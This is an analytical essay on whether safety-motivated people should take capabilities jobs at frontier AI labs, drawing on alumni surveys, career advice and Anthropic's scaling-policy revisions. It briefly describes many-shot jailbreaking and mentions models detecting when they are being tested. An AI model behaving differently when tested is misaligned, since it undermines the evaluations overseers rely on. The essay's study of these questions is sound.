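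Respondents may well apply different standards. An engineer who builds reward models, for example, could honestly choose either category. About 35 respondents said they worked on alignment or control. If three or four of them were doing work that mainly made models more capable, the share in capabilities would rise from 1.4% to about 6%. An outside classifier might well have moved the startup job from capabilities to safety, which would lower the share.

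Classifying respondents by employer rather than by their own label doesn't show how many do capabilities work either. The unsigned analysis of the 2025 MATS survey has one column for AI safety organisations and another for frontier labs. Among 18 respondents from one cohort, it places 94% in the first and 100% in the second. Nearly all of them are therefore in both columns, perhaps because a job on a lab's safety team counts towards each. The analysis has no category for capabilities work, and using the frontier-lab column instead would give a figure that is far too high.

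### People change jobs

A survey records only what someone was doing when they answered. In 2024 a representative of MATS mentioned an alumnus who had joined a capabilities team at a frontier lab and moved to safety projects as soon as possible. A survey would have counted this person under capabilities in the first months of the job and under safety a year later. Others presumably move in the opposite direction, and a reorganisation can change someone's work without changing their employer or job title.

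The results also depend on how soon a programme surveys its alumni. MATS followed up 18 scholars from its spring 2024 extension after about five months, when some would still be looking for work. The earliest alumni in the larger survey had finished about two years before they answered. It would be better to report where each cohort was after one, two and three years, and how many people had spent any time in capabilities work. The eight-to-one ratio may come from records detailed enough for this, but a single ratio can't show whether people tend to leave capabilities jobs or stay in them.

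### Training is not the same as motive

None of these figures shows how many people in capabilities jobs are safety-motivated. MATS selects for concern about catastrophic risk, but its fellows vary in how concerned they are. In the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors rated their scholars' commitment to reducing the risk from AI from one to ten. The median was eight, and 85% of scholars scored six or more. A five described someone who was partly motivated by the risk but might switch focus entirely if working on it became too inconvenient.

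A critic pointed out that many of the mentors worked at or closely with frontier labs, and so might not be the best judges of whether a scholar wanted a lab job for its prestige. MATS answered that mentors at the labs had given lower ratings on average than the others (7.3 compared with 8.0). The lab mentors may have been stricter, or they may have had less committed scholars, which the critic thought much more likely.

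An alumnus on a pretraining team may have taken the job to reduce risk, may have stopped worrying about it, or may never have worried much. The figures also don't measure the programme's effect on alumni's careers. Some alumni would have gone to a frontier lab anyway, and some of those in safety would otherwise have joined a capabilities team.

### Who is missing from every count

The largest gap in the count is people who never joined a programme. Kidd's figure of 446 fellows excludes the 200 to 300 people who, he told The Cognitive Revolution, had taken only training courses that MATS helped to run. Many more learned about AI risk from student groups, books or friends, and then applied directly to a lab. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, told Coefficient Giving that he entered the field through a Harvard student group and an interpretability bootcamp. If he had joined a capabilities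 team instead, a count limited to the nine fellowships could easily have missed him.

In its 2023 survey, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and only 2% (six people) named MATS. The sample was not representative, MATS was still small and new, and some respondents may have attended it without ranking it in their top four. Still, the results suggest that a census of MATS alumni would have missed most of this group.

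Kidd has put the size of the AI safety field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time equivalents, well above the 1,100 in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. If 80% of 446 MATS fellows work in safety, they number about 357, which is about a third of the field on the smaller estimate and less than a fifth on Kidd's. At least two-thirds of the people in safety work would then have come from outside MATS. No comparable figure exists for safety-motivated people in capabilities jobs, because nobody has published a survey of the labs' capabilities staff about their motives.

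Some of the people missing from these counts may also have mattered far more than the average graduate. Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI before MATS existed, is not in any of them.

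## What reasons do they give for taking these jobs?

The evidence on why people take capabilities jobs comes from interviews, public posts and the advice that people in the field give one another. Some of it comes from people in related jobs. Joe Carlsmith, for example, left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He wrote an essay about the move and showed it to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it. Such accounts can be sincere, but people who explain a career choice in public tend to emphasise the reasons that justify it.

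Some of these reasons concern the whole lab. Jacob Coxon said in his resignation thread that Anthropic's staff "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). If that argument works, it justifies almost any job at the company. Other reasons concern the particular role and depend on what one person adds by taking it. Some of these could hold even at a lab that does more harm than good.

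### Nick Joseph's account

Nick Joseph, a cofounder of Anthropic and then its head of training, explained his choice in a 2024 interview. He said he doesn't think of capabilities and safety as separate tracks in a race, because a lot of safety work relies on advances in capabilities. His example was many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that gets a model to break its rules by filling a very long prompt with examples of bad behaviour. One of Anthropic's safety teams could study it only because the company had models that accepted long prompts. But models that can't accept long prompts don't have this weakness, so capabilities work had also created the problem.

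Joseph accepted that people in jobs like his might be speeding up something very dangerous. He advised anyone considering one to ask the lab's staff, "How does your work on capabilities lead to a better outcome?" He said applicants should then get the views of the lab's safety team and of safety researchers elsewhere. He also advised them to look at the lab's record and governance, and to judge whether it will still follow its plan in five years.

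The behaviour of Anthropic's safety team helped convince Joseph that he was "maybe not doing evil". Before Anthropic launched its Opus model, a critical research project needed more people than Joseph's team could spare. At a company retreat, he asked Ethan Perez, one of the safety leads, for help, and Perez and most of his own team worked on the project for the next two weeks. Joseph concluded that the safety team also thought it critical for Anthropic to stay at the frontier.

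They probably did think so, but people who believe Anthropic shouldn't be at the frontier are unlikely to join its safety team. 80,000 Hours warns that a company's employees "are selected for their belief in the company's decisions", so an applicant who listens only to them will get a biased picture. The story is also a first-hand example of safety researchers working on a product launch, though they seem to have done so willingly.

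The more useful part of Joseph's advice is therefore to consult outsiders and check the record, because a good reputation isn't enough. Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026), and resigned after four months.

### What the experts and career advisers recommend

80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered especially well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a role that advances capabilities. It chose people with a range of views, and eleven replied. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* prints their answers in full. They fall roughly into four groups:

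| Overall advice | Experts | Typical reasoning or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly in favour | 2 | One person adds little to capabilities, and the skills and influence they gain are worth more |
| Depends on the job | 5 | A junior job that teaches useful skills may be fine; making the training of large models more efficient usually isn't |
| Sceptical by default | 1 | The research needs a big payoff of some other kind |
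| Opposed, with narrow exceptions | 3 | Capabilities are already outpacing alignment; any advance that does happen should stay private |

80,000 Hours thinks the answers probably fairly reflect the views of all 22 experts. But it picked the experts itself, and because they are anonymous, readers can't tell which of them work at a lab or own shares in one.

Much of the disagreement is about how harmful it is to lose time. One expert in favour doubted that bringing powerful AI closer now would reduce safety much. An opponent gave a hypothetical example of how it might. Suppose a safety problem would take 20 years to solve before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people across most intellectual work), but 10 years once researchers have such a system to study. Suppose also that someone will cause a catastrophe five years after AGI arrives. Researchers could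 do half the work in those five years, so they would need ten years before AGI to do the other half. If AGI is less than ten years away, every year of acceleration leaves more of the problem unsolved. The example applies only to problems that can't be rushed, and the opponent admitted that few people can tell which problems those are.

80,000 Hours used these answers in writing its career review, which has since become more cautious. In June 2023, 80,000 Hours wrote that advancing capabilities was "probably harmful" overall, but that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would not be harmful and could even help. It guessed that recommending such roles was sometimes right, but said it could easily change its mind. It told readers to avoid work on training efficiency, marketing, commercialisation and fundraising unless they felt "awesome" about the lab.

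In its latest version, which dates mainly from August 2024, 80,000 Hours applies this warning to the vast majority of jobs at frontier labs, including design, human resources and operations, and no longer includes the reassurance about junior roles. In 2023 it listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance and security among the main advantages of working there. The later list omits this and adds the disadvantage that financial and social incentives can make it harder to think objectively about risk. 80,000 Hours also became more willing to compare labs. It had been "really not sure" which to recommend, but the update describes concerns about OpenAI and cites an outside scorecard that ranked Anthropic first for avoiding extreme risks.

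Its overall verdict was "it's complicated" both times, but a reader looking for support for joining a pretraining team would have found it more easily in 2023.

### Someone else would do the job

Frontier labs get many applications, so refusing an offer may seem to change nothing. One of the experts in favour of capabilities roles estimated that, if everyone contributed equally, a year's work by one person would bring AI forward by about an hour and a half. The estimate treats the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021 as the whole field, so one more person would increase it by 1/6,000.

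The 6,000 authors don't contribute equally, though. An expert on the opposing side argued that AI talent is extremely concentrated, with the best researchers and engineers each making large amounts of progress single-handedly. Another said that most academic machine learning doesn't address the main obstacles to AGI. Someone joining a pretraining team therefore shouldn't be compared with all 6,000, because far fewer people do the most important work there.

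80,000 Hours considers replaceability a weak argument. Hiring is imperfect, but a job offer is some evidence that the person would do the work better than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the labs are short of talent, in which case an extra engineer would increase the amount of work done. Similarly, Joseph thought that AI progress was limited by people and time rather than by data or computing power.

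Defenders can make the more modest claim that one engineer's contribution to capabilities is small rather than zero. The other expert in favour took this view, arguing that speeding up AI is bad but that one engineer or researcher usually has only a small effect, which other benefits can outweigh. This is more plausible, particularly for a junior employee. But then replaceability isn't really a reason to take the job. It only reduces how much good the job has to do in other ways, and as with Christiano's work on RLHF, being easy to replace can reduce that good too.

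### Skills and reputation for later

Some people see a capabilities job as training for safety work. One expert thought that for someone early in their career, the benefit of the skills gained at a lab probably outweighs the harm of a junior contribution to capabilities. The expert thought this held even for many people who consider capabilities work quite harmful, but suggested asking about jobs on the lab's safety teams first, since an applicant might not have to choose between pure capabilities work and nothing.

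The main objection is that the person who finishes the training may no longer want to do safety work. Another expert said they would not be surprised to hear of someone who joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, befriended AI researchers, came to admire the systems, and ended up calling the risk overblown. This person would have changed their mind without hearing any argument that would have convinced them at the start. The expert who recommended labs for their training had a less dramatic worry, that people get comfortable, keep getting promoted and never quite get around to the most important safety work.

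Both experts still supported some of these jobs. The one who imagined the convert supported them only if the employee kept friends who worry about AI and kept reading about the risks. This condition seems sensible, but neither expert offered evidence that it works. At least one MATS alumnus moved from a capabilities team to safety projects, but no one has published figures on how many people make that move and how many intend to but never do.

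The plan also requires enough time to use the training. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that Coxon told an audience at Stanford in November 2026 that technically minded students had about a year to contribute at frontier labs before recursive self-improvement took over. "You've got a year to add something, and after that, it's all politics," he said. Someone who joins a pretraining team today to prepare for a safety career in the 2030s is assuming that Coxon is far too pessimistic, which he may be. That assumption is awkward for anyone who took the job because they think powerful AI is close.

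A lab job can help or hurt a researcher's reputation. 80,000 Hours notes that employers who value independence, such as governments and outside evaluators, may be wary of former lab staff, especially those who still own shares. But about 200 people came to hear Coxon speak at Stanford, and they might not have come to hear someone who had never trained a frontier model.

### Influence on colleagues

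Capabilities teams will exist whether or not people worried about safety join them, and some defenders of taking these jobs would rather the teams included a few such people. They fear that if the most worried employees feel the most pressure to leave, each resignation will make the team less cautious on average.

One of the experts in favour argued that AI safety researchers do much of their good by influencing norms and organisations, rather than through their research. People outside the safety field will have to adopt its most important ideas, so it helps if some of their colleagues already understand those ideas. A pretraining engineer who objects to a training run may also be taken more seriously than a safety specialist, because the people running it know that the engineer understands the work and wants it to succeed.

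80,000 Hours now advises that wanting to influence a lab's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to work there, although it can be a bonus. Labs can also easily influence the people who join them. One expert who was fairly open to lab jobs had noticed that people at capabilities labs tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that motivated reasoning and social conformity explained much of this.

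Gaining influence also requires doing the capabilities work well. The other expert in favour advised employees to spend at least 95% of their time doing the job well and the rest raising concerns, because criticism is far more powerful when it comes from a high performer. In a 40-hour week, that means at least 38 hours of capabilities work. An engineer who holds back because the work seems dangerous will lose the standing that was supposed to justify taking the job.

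Whether a capabilities job is a good way to lobby for safety depends heavily on seniority. One expert supported taking very senior roles for this purpose but opposed taking junior ones. A critic of such jobs argued that an ordinary employee would have little chance of changing OpenAI, since members of its board had lost their seats after trying. A defender replied that board members are a poor comparison, because they have other jobs and rarely meet the staff, while colleagues work together all day. Daily contact does help an engineer persuade a team, but it doesn't give the engineer a say in when the company launches a model.

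Coxon thinks labs respond to their employees, but not in the way this argument needs. He told the Stanford audience that labs give only "lip service" to slowing down, to appease their staff and avoid a mass exodus. If he is right, employees have power mainly because they could all leave, and so far that power has produced statements but no slowdown.

Another expert thought AI risk depended mostly on whether the leading labs could deal with each other and the public in good faith. They would approve of someone taking a capabilities job at a major lab if that person could honestly persuade the lab to lower by 1% its estimate of the chance that a rival would betray it after building transformative AI first. They thought a 0.1% reduction might be too small and 10% would be more than enough. Hardly any engineer could measure such an effect, and the expert advised people who can't judge their own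 influence to stay out of capabilities research.

### Seeing danger early and reporting it

An engineer on a training team may notice a dangerous ability or a skipped safeguard before outsiders can. One defender of capabilities jobs pointed out that several OpenAI employees had already exposed bad behaviour at the company. This person thought the good done by one whistleblower outweighed the harm done by several people who adopted the lab's way of thinking.

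A former whistleblower at the media company News Corp disagreed. They had found whistleblowing extremely difficult and did not expect many people to accept that much disruption to their lives. They predicted that more people would come to share a lab's views than would blow the whistle on it, and suspected that people who join a lab to advance their careers are among the least likely to risk those careers.

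Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he did give something up. The resignation post with his warning got more than 100 million views within a day, by Thompson's count, and dozens of politicians called for new safety rules.

But he didn't expose a hidden danger or a broken rule. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but worried about what the pressure would lead to later. He also said that models detecting when they are being tested was "just a daily fact" of working with them, a problem Bengio and colleagues had already reported. His most useful inside information was his claim, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press and express fear in private.

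Two safety leads still at Anthropic backed up his account of what AI developers believe. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and Samuel Marks said that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Safety staff like them can also discover problems early, because they test models before release. The need for whistleblowers is a good reason to want worried people inside the labs, but a weaker reason for them to work on capabilities. Whistleblowers on capabilities teams are most useful for reporting things that only a training team would see, such as a risky design decision early in pretraining.

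### Being much better at capabilities work

Someone who has spent years learning to train large models may be exceptionally good at it but only average at alignment research. One expert suggested that people early in their careers should probably take a technical lab job if it interests them more and suits them better than their other options. Safety jobs at the labs are also scarce. A researcher about to start one wrote that far more people want to join safety teams than the labs can hire.

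Critics think talent makes the problem worse, because someone who is exceptionally good at capabilities work speeds up AI more. One of the opposed experts argued that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has twice the impact, because they slow capabilities and speed up safety. "Twice" is too simple an estimate, since the lab will hire someone else and the person may be less good at safety. But the argument points to a conflict between two popular reasons for taking these jobs, because a person can't easily claim to be unusually good at capabilities work and also claim that anyone else would do it about as well.

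Safety and capabilities work also share more skills than people who give this reason assume. Anthropic's alignment team trains models and runs large experiments, as its capabilities teams do, so a strong training engineer has many of the skills it needs. 80,000 Hours also recommends jobs in information security and at companies that build useful products, for example in medicine, without pushing AI towards transformative abilities. This reason for taking a capabilities job is strongest for someone with a narrow specialism, such as making training run faster on a particular chip, but even that person could probably find work outside the frontier labs.

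Some people may end up in capabilities jobs without planning to. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles instead, but it doesn't say how often this happens or which companies do it. A lab that tells applicants they would be better suited to capabilities has its own reasons for thinking so.

### Reasons people state less often

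Money is the most obvious reason. 80,000 Hours lists high pay among the advantages of working at frontier labs, and reports that some employees stay longer than they think they should because of it. A few people openly defend taking the money as a way to fund good causes. One wrote that some safety-concerned people had got equity worth millions or tens of millions of dollars by joining a lab early, and that a few were billionaires on paper. Nobody has published figures on how much of this money goes to reducing AI risk.

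Pay better explains why someone would join a lab than why they would choose capabilities work over safety work once there, because the labs also pay their technical safety staff very well. Money doesn't keep everyone. Coxon gave up a pay package when he left, although he still owns shares in OpenAI, which would have made that easier. How pay affects the judgement of people who stay is a separate question from why they joined.

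Interest in the work probably matters a great deal, but people rarely mention it because it doesn't justify taking the job. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto divides lab staff into two groups. Some would rather be doing anything else, but work on AI because they think it will kill everyone without them. Others wouldn't want to do any other work, and think they will help AI save people. This is a commentator's sketch, and many people must belong to both groups, since it would be odd to spend years on pretraining without enjoying it.

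There is similarly little evidence on status as a reason. 80,000 Hours counts prestige as an advantage of lab jobs, and the researcher who was about to join a safety team thought these jobs had become even more prestigious. One expert opposed to taking these jobs told readers to avoid colleagues who would be sad about not publishing exciting papers "for great prestige". None of these sources measures how many people took a job for status. People may also find it easy to call status "career capital", since the same job title can impress both a government and friends.

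Several of the most senior people building AI have publicly warned of its dangers, so disbelief in the danger doesn't explain why they do it, though it surely explains why many others do. Thompson describes a July 2026 open letter, signed by more than 1,000 people, that warned of "a real risk" of AI development accelerating beyond human understanding or control. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Thompson was struck that most people who give such warnings then go back to work and build more powerful AI.

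The letter can't show what the average pretraining engineer believes, because people who weren't worried had no reason to sign it. A signatory could also believe the risk is real but small. Safety-motivated people took capabilities jobs because of the danger, so disbelief in it can't explain why they joined, but it could explain why they stay if working at the lab has convinced them that the danger was never so great.

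## Does a safety-minded lab justify building frontier models?

An engineer who believes that Anthropic makes AI safer overall has a simple reason to join its pretraining team. Stronger models help Anthropic, so the job does some good even if the engineer never persuades a colleague or reports a problem. But this reasoning holds only if Anthropic does make AI safer overall.

### Anthropic's argument

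Anthropic's founders had done a great deal to speed up AI before they started the company. In 2019 several of them worked out scaling laws, which showed that developers could predictably make AI smarter by building larger models and training them on more data. The same team led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI, as Anthropic recounted in a 2023 statement of its views. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, had also worked on AI's risks since 2016 and co-wrote the 2017 RLHF paper. He and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021.

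Their argument for building frontier models runs roughly like this:

1. Powerful AI is coming anyway. In 2023 Anthropic pointed out that training a leading system cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers had plenty of room to keep scaling up.
2. Safety research needs frontier models, because large models differ from small ones in sudden and unpredictable ways.
3. A leading lab can shape what other labs and governments do.
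4. Customers' money pays for the research and keeps the lab at the frontier.

The prediction that powerful AI is coming is easier to defend now than it was in 2021, though the founders' work on GPT-3 helped it come true. The need for frontier models is also real, but it justifies less than Anthropic uses it to justify. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic warned against leaving the most careful researchers with systems "far behind the frontier". A lab could avoid that by keeping its models nearly as capable as its rivals', without ever training the world's most capable model.

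A safety-minded lab's reason to lead is mainly the hope of influencing other companies, an idea Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates do this, he reports, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He believes the effect extends to customers and the media, and that people underestimate it because it is so decentralised.

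This is a chief executive's recollection, and he doesn't name the practices. The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, is better evidence. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar frameworks. But this kind of influence can also spread bad practices. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

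Amodei also acknowledges that although a leading company can pull the others upward with more force, "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. That concession is important for anyone considering a capabilities job there, because a slower Anthropic could keep some of the benefit, though he doesn't estimate how much, while doing less of the harm.

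The argument about money was challenged early on the Effective Altruism Forum by a reader of the 2023 statement, who thought that releasing Claude would only intensify the race and asked Anthropic to be explicit if the purpose was to fund safety research. The sums have since become very large. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Safety research alone could hardly need that much, so most of the money must go on training frontier models and running them for customers. It therefore helps safety mainly by keeping Anthropic in the race, and its value depends on the other arguments for having a safety-minded lab there.

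Anthropic's 2023 statement also described a pessimistic scenario in which safety techniques can't prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic's role would then be to gather evidence of this, sound the alarm and push for a halt. The statement added that everyone should assume they might be in this scenario until they have enough evidence to rule it out. The plan therefore depends on the company being willing to argue against its own product when that product is most valuable.

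### Did it promise not to push the frontier?

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith finds at least some evidence that early investors got the impression Anthropic would avoid advancing the state of the art. He thinks this impression probably helped the company's credibility among people worried about safety.

Anthropic described this more carefully in 2023, as a balancing act. It wrote that it had to make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but couldn't let excessive caution slow down vital research. Its early conduct fit the cautious side of this balance. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it only when the gap between Claude and other public systems had narrowed.

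That restraint didn't last. In March 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals on most of the common tests. By April 2026 it had built Mythos Preview, a model capable of finding more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in supposedly secure networks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic withheld that model from release, which was a costly precaution. But a lab can push the frontier without releasing a model, by using it internally to build the next one.

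Carlsmith concludes that Anthropic's reluctance was genuine but did not last. He thinks breaking a promise is worse than benefiting from a sincere reluctance that later disappears, and he faults the company if it did make the promise. The 2023 statement contains no such promise, and what the founders told investors privately is still disputed. The distinction matters less to employees. Someone who joined in 2022 to help a lab that stayed behind its rivals was working two years later for one that advertised its lead.

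### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy barred the company from moving on to a more dangerous model until it had safeguards to match the model's abilities. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea with the evaluation group METR in 2023, explains that one goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

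Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the revisions:

| Version | Effective | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | More flexible rules; six months between rounds of testing instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two separate thresholds for AI that automates AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
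| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with public safety goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold; Anthropic stays free to pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Company's oversight trust can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Same structure; still the current version on 2 December 2026 |

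In November 2026 a group that included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The log supports the claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges but mostly contradicts the claim that it did so quietly. Anthropic announced the 2026 rewrite in a public post. In 2024 it listed its failures to meet the first policy, such as finishing one set of tests three days late and leaving basic techniques out of others, and judged that these had posed minimal risk. It then doubled the time allowed between tests, arguing that this would help avoid rushed work.

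The criticism that Anthropic changed its policy quietly fits version 2.2 best. That version narrowed a security standard in a footnote, and Anthropic described the change as minor. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Carlsmith, who hadn't looked into the change in detail, thought it might have been reasonable but that it showed the limits of voluntary policies.

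The 2026 rewrite matters far more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company calls the recommendations a guide to its own work but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave up the older commitment because it expected to face this situation, which it acknowledges "has not yet arisen".

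Anthropic still commits to delaying development and release in one situation, when it has built a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it may never apply in a close race.

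If rivals are close, Anthropic can justify going ahead partly by arguing that its systems add little to the danger other labs already pose, which it calls marginal risk analysis. When this argument plays a major part in a decision, the company must publish what it knows about its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and describe its efforts to get governments to act. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must both approve. These requirements are real checks on how the company justifies going ahead, but they don't stop it from doing so.

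GovAI thinks it is better for Anthropic to admit its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. That seems right as far as honesty goes. But an employee who joined because Anthropic had promised to stop at dangerous thresholds has lost that reason, and now has to trust the judgement of the people who decide whether to stop.

### Is it racing towards self-improvement?

The signatories' main charge is that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". Two of them founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. According to the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Anthropic privately pitched investors in 2023 on an algorithm for "AI self-teaching" and in 2026 removed key tripwires for self-improvement from its scaling policy.

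The first of these claims overstates the secrecy. In the same year as the pitch, Anthropic publicly named two early signs of a feedback loop: models that wrote code for AI researchers, and its own method of replacing some human feedback with AI feedback. It warned that such loops could make the transition to advanced AI especially swift, so readers knew that it saw the danger and was doing some of the work itself.

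The claim about tripwires is partly right. From March 2025 the policy had a lower threshold for AI that could fully automate entry-level research and a higher one for a dramatic acceleration of progress. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the lower one. Two weeks later it published the rewrite, and the current version lists only a high threshold. Anthropic adds that earlier thresholds might be sensible.

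The remaining threshold is demanding. Models have to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company has to see or expect AI progress at twice its normal rate, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which together amount to a ninefold increase. At twice the normal rate, a year would bring two such increases, or an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

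Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't crossed the threshold by itself.

METR reached a similar view after studying Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July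 models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That precaution would be sensible whether a lab feared a race or wanted to win one.

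In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's IPO documents, self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. That supports the signatories' account of what Anthropic is doing, but its motive is harder to establish. Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and by late 2026 he was calling for the whole industry to slow down. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety measures could catch up. But in the essay accompanying the pause, Amodei maintained that pausing AI development itself was neither feasible nor desirable.

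Readers of the IPO documents disagree about how candid Anthropic was. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls the warnings to investors the wildest in history and notes that the risk section is nearly 70,000 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down the danger by mentioning the risk to human survival only briefly and treating alignment as a fairly ordinary problem. Both could be right, since a long list of risks can still give little space to the most serious one.

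### Carlsmith's verdict

Carlsmith wrote his essay in November 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and before its public listing. He had spent nearly seven years studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy. His new work on Claude's character isn't a typical capabilities job.

His "first-pass view" is that Anthropic is net positive for the world in expectation. He argues that frontier labs are unusually well placed to do certain useful things, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. These include alignment research on frontier models, public demonstrations of alarming behaviour, and support for regulation and pauses. He thinks the value of this work outweighs what Anthropic adds to the race. When he imagines the current situation with and without the company, he feels worse about the world without it.

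He also has a very bleak view of what the company is doing. He puts the probability that the technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic itself has "a serious chance of causing or playing an important role" in human extinction or disempowerment. He doesn't think any developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he can describe is to get lucky, or to have AI systems solve the problem while people struggle to check their work. In his view, medical and economic benefits don't justify the risk, and the only viable justification for building superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway.

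These positions are consistent, because a company can reduce the total danger while being one of the most likely causes of a disaster, if most of the danger would exist without it. But the judgement is then very sensitive to small errors. It reverses if Anthropic adds slightly more to the race, or slightly less to safety, than Carlsmith thinks. He admits he is less sure than he would like to be.

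Almost everything on Carlsmith's list of useful actions is safety research, disclosure or advocacy. Capabilities staff contribute to these only indirectly, by keeping the company at the frontier. He is also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic taking such actions when they would cripple its business. He thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

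A small number of people would make that decision. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, while the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If so, employees have some formal power in a crisis, but only if they act with the founders.

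### Would the world be worse without Anthropic?

A simple model shows what this question turns on. Let *s* be the chance that Anthropic is the first to build extremely powerful AI. Let *d* be how much lower the risk of catastrophe is if Anthropic gets there first and not a rival, and *n* how much Anthropic's example lowers the risk when a rival gets there first. Finally, let *a* be the risk that Anthropic adds by leaving everyone less time to prepare. Its existence then reduces the total risk by:

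$$sd + (1-s)n - a$$

The numbers below are invented, to compare a lab that leads with one that follows closely behind:

| | Leads | Follows |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting there first (*s*) | 30% | 10% |
| Reduction in risk if it does (*d*) | 10 points | 10 points |
| Reduction in risk at rivals (*n*) | 2 points | 1.5 points |
| Risk added by acceleration (*a*) | 3 points | 0.5 points |
| Total reduction in risk | 1.4 points | 1.85 points |

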